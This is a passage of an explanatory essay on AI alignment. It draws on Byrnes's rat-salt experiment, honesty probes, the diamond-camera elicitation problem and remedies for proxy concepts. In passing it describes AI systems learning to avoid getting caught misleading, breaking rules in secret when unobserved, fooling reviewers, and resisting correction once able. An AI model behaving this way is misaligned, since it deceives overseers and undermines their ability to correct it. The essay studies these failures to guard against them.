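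The developers could use examples where people know the answer to train a second network to read the AI's internal activity and report whether the diamond is still there. One such network would report what the AI knows, and another would predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would give correct answers in every example, so the training could produce either. Their answers would differ only when the person was fooled, which is when the developers would most need the truth.

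One hope is that training would favour reporting what the AI knows, because that is the simpler task. Byrnes is sceptical that this would work for a similar pair of rules, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to keep track of what someone else believes. He expects the AI to learn the second rule first, because people visibly react when they catch it misleading them. The probe that worked on several types of truth gives some grounds for hope, but researchers had to test it on statements whose truth they already knew.

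### What the rat has that an AI may lack

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's hardwired circuits train the parts that learn. The salt experiment is an attractive example of this, but it relies on an advantage that an AI system may not have.

Whenever salt reaches a rat's tongue, its taste cells signal that the outcome was salty. They do so throughout the rat's life, even when the salt is disgusting, so the rat's brain can keep correcting its predictions of saltiness. The rat can also change everything it believes about levers and cages without an ontological crisis, because the meaning of the taste signal does not depend on those beliefs.

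No sensor detects honesty or human welfare in this way. Human compassion may be the closest natural equivalent. In the 2025 essay on sculpting desires, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem contains simple detectors for human faces, voices and touch, which train a more flexible model to recognize when a thought involves another person. The model learns only while the detectors show that someone is present, but it keeps working at other times, so people can feel for someone they have only read about.

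Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary offer to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI that learned only from the visible results of its actions could instead become more attracted to breaking rules in secret each time it did so and nothing bad followed.

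This suggests a way to train an AI's detector for human welfare. Developers could update the detector only in situations where they had good evidence of people's welfare, and leave it running without updates everywhere else. Hidden harm would then not teach the detector that harm is acceptable. But faces and voices are only proxies for welfare, since people can feel sorry for cartoon characters. The rat's taste signal is a proxy too, and it makes lithium attractive.

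*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses other ways the approach could fail. The AI might care about the wrong group of beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence, and desires about the future might eventually overwhelm these virtues. Byrnes similarly worries that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society.

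Developers could find an AI's concept of someone else's honesty by showing it examples, but they may want it to value its own honesty, which is harder to locate. Byrnes notes that finding the internal activity for "I am being helpful" requires examples in which the AI is sincerely helpful. Its behaviour alone cannot show whether it is sincere or pretending. The same problem applies to finding the activity for "I am being honest". Developers could give the AI a fact and check whether it reports the fact accurately, but this would catch only simple lies and miss true answers chosen to mislead.

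The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different objection in 2020, in a debate about Byrnes's first essay on the salt experiment. Byrnes had written that the rat's genes seemed to have installed a goal. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had favoured rats for leaving descendants, yet rats ended up with no concept of doing so, only complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive. On this view, the experiment is a warning, because natural selection produced a proxy for leaving descendants.

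Byrnes answered that he was comparing AI developers to the genome, not evolution. The genome contains instructions for building an evaluator, as a developer might write code for one, and these instructions affect what the rat wants. The two positions are compatible. The experiment is good evidence that a hardwired rule can redirect learned wants toward a taste, but it gives little reason to think anyone could write such a rule for human welfare, since evolution did not produce one even for genetic fitness.

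*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the comparison. It argues that an organism's values come from many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times to help it stay alive, and that no single formula could replace them. An AI has no body to maintain in this way, which the paper describes as partly reassuring because the AI would have no inherent drive to survive at others' expense. But it also means that nothing would naturally keep the AI's evaluator tied to what matters. The rat's ancestors were less likely to survive if they ignored salt when they needed it, whereas an AI with a mistaken idea of welfare might still work perfectly well.

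Developers have one advantage over the rat's genome because they can let an AI's planner calculate the reward for any situation it imagines. In the 2020 debate, another participant pointed out that a planner with this ability would solve the salt task easily. Byrnes agreed, but he thinks the brain's planner has to learn about reward from past experience. The calculation would take a few lines of code for an AI that needs salt, but nobody knows how to write it for human welfare.

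### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to teach the AI the concept before steering the AI toward it. Byrnes suggests that an AI could begin by learning passively from data, without acting. Developers would make the edit once the AI understood human flourishing but before it was able and willing to resist. That period may be short, and developers might not recognize it. The training would also need examples that separate human flourishing from the things that usually accompany it, such as people who are healthy but miserable, or free but lonely.

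Teaching the concept is training, but the later edit counts as redirecting without retraining. The salt-lever rats also learned first. If developers discover after the edit that the concept is missing, they have to train the model further.

Developers can train an AI to predict features that nobody values yet, in case they matter later. For example, it could learn to predict whether an action will injure someone, mislead them or limit their choices, without those predictions affecting what it does. If developers later decide that one of these features matters, they can give its prediction a weight without changing anything the AI has learned. Among the remedies, this is the clearest case of redirecting without retraining. It resembles the approach in *Reward Bases*, where a simulated animal tracked water separately from food before it was thirsty.

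The predictors can learn the mistakes in their training labels. Suppose human reviewers label 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. They catch 90 of the lies and mark the other 10 as honest. A predictor that detected every lie would disagree with 10 of the labels, while one that predicted the reviewers' judgments would disagree with none. Training would favour the second, and more labels from the same reviewers would not fix this. Developers would need some statements whose truth they knew independently, perhaps because they had planted the facts themselves.

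Before giving a concept a high value, developers can test whether they have found the concept or a proxy for it by using cases where only one is present. Byrnes acknowledges that the activity he finds with his videos might instead represent a person saying "human flourishing", or a person saying it in a video. Developers could play the model a silent film of a thriving town, then a recording of someone saying the words during a famine. Activity that appeared only in the second case would represent the phrase. Byrnes also proposes examining what the relevant neurons connect to.

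Neither running such tests nor choosing a better direction in the same network requires retraining. But a network that does not distinguish flourishing from its proxy needs further training to learn the difference. The tests also cover only the proxies that someone has thought of, so they may miss the cases that matter most.

For those cases, an AI could keep several versions of a concept and not act where they disagree. Suppose one version of flourishing gives more weight to contentment and another to freedom, and the AI scores three plans with both.

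| Plan | Score for contentment | Score for freedom | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a clinic | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Give everyone the contentment drug | 9 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that averaged each plan's scores would hand out the drug, while one that judged each plan by its lower score would open the clinic. The AI can apply the lower-score rule with the concepts it already has, so this counts as redirecting without retraining. If it instead asked people about the drug and updated its concepts with their answers, it would be learning what the outcome is worth, much as a rat does in incentive learning.

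This kind of caution could stop the AI from acting at all in a very unfamiliar situation, where every useful plan might score badly on at least one version of the concept. Its developers could then fall behind competitors with less careful systems. The rule also doesn't protect against mistakes that all the versions share. If the AI learned them all from the same reviewers, a plan that fooled the reviewers could score highly on every version, and the AI would go ahead with it.
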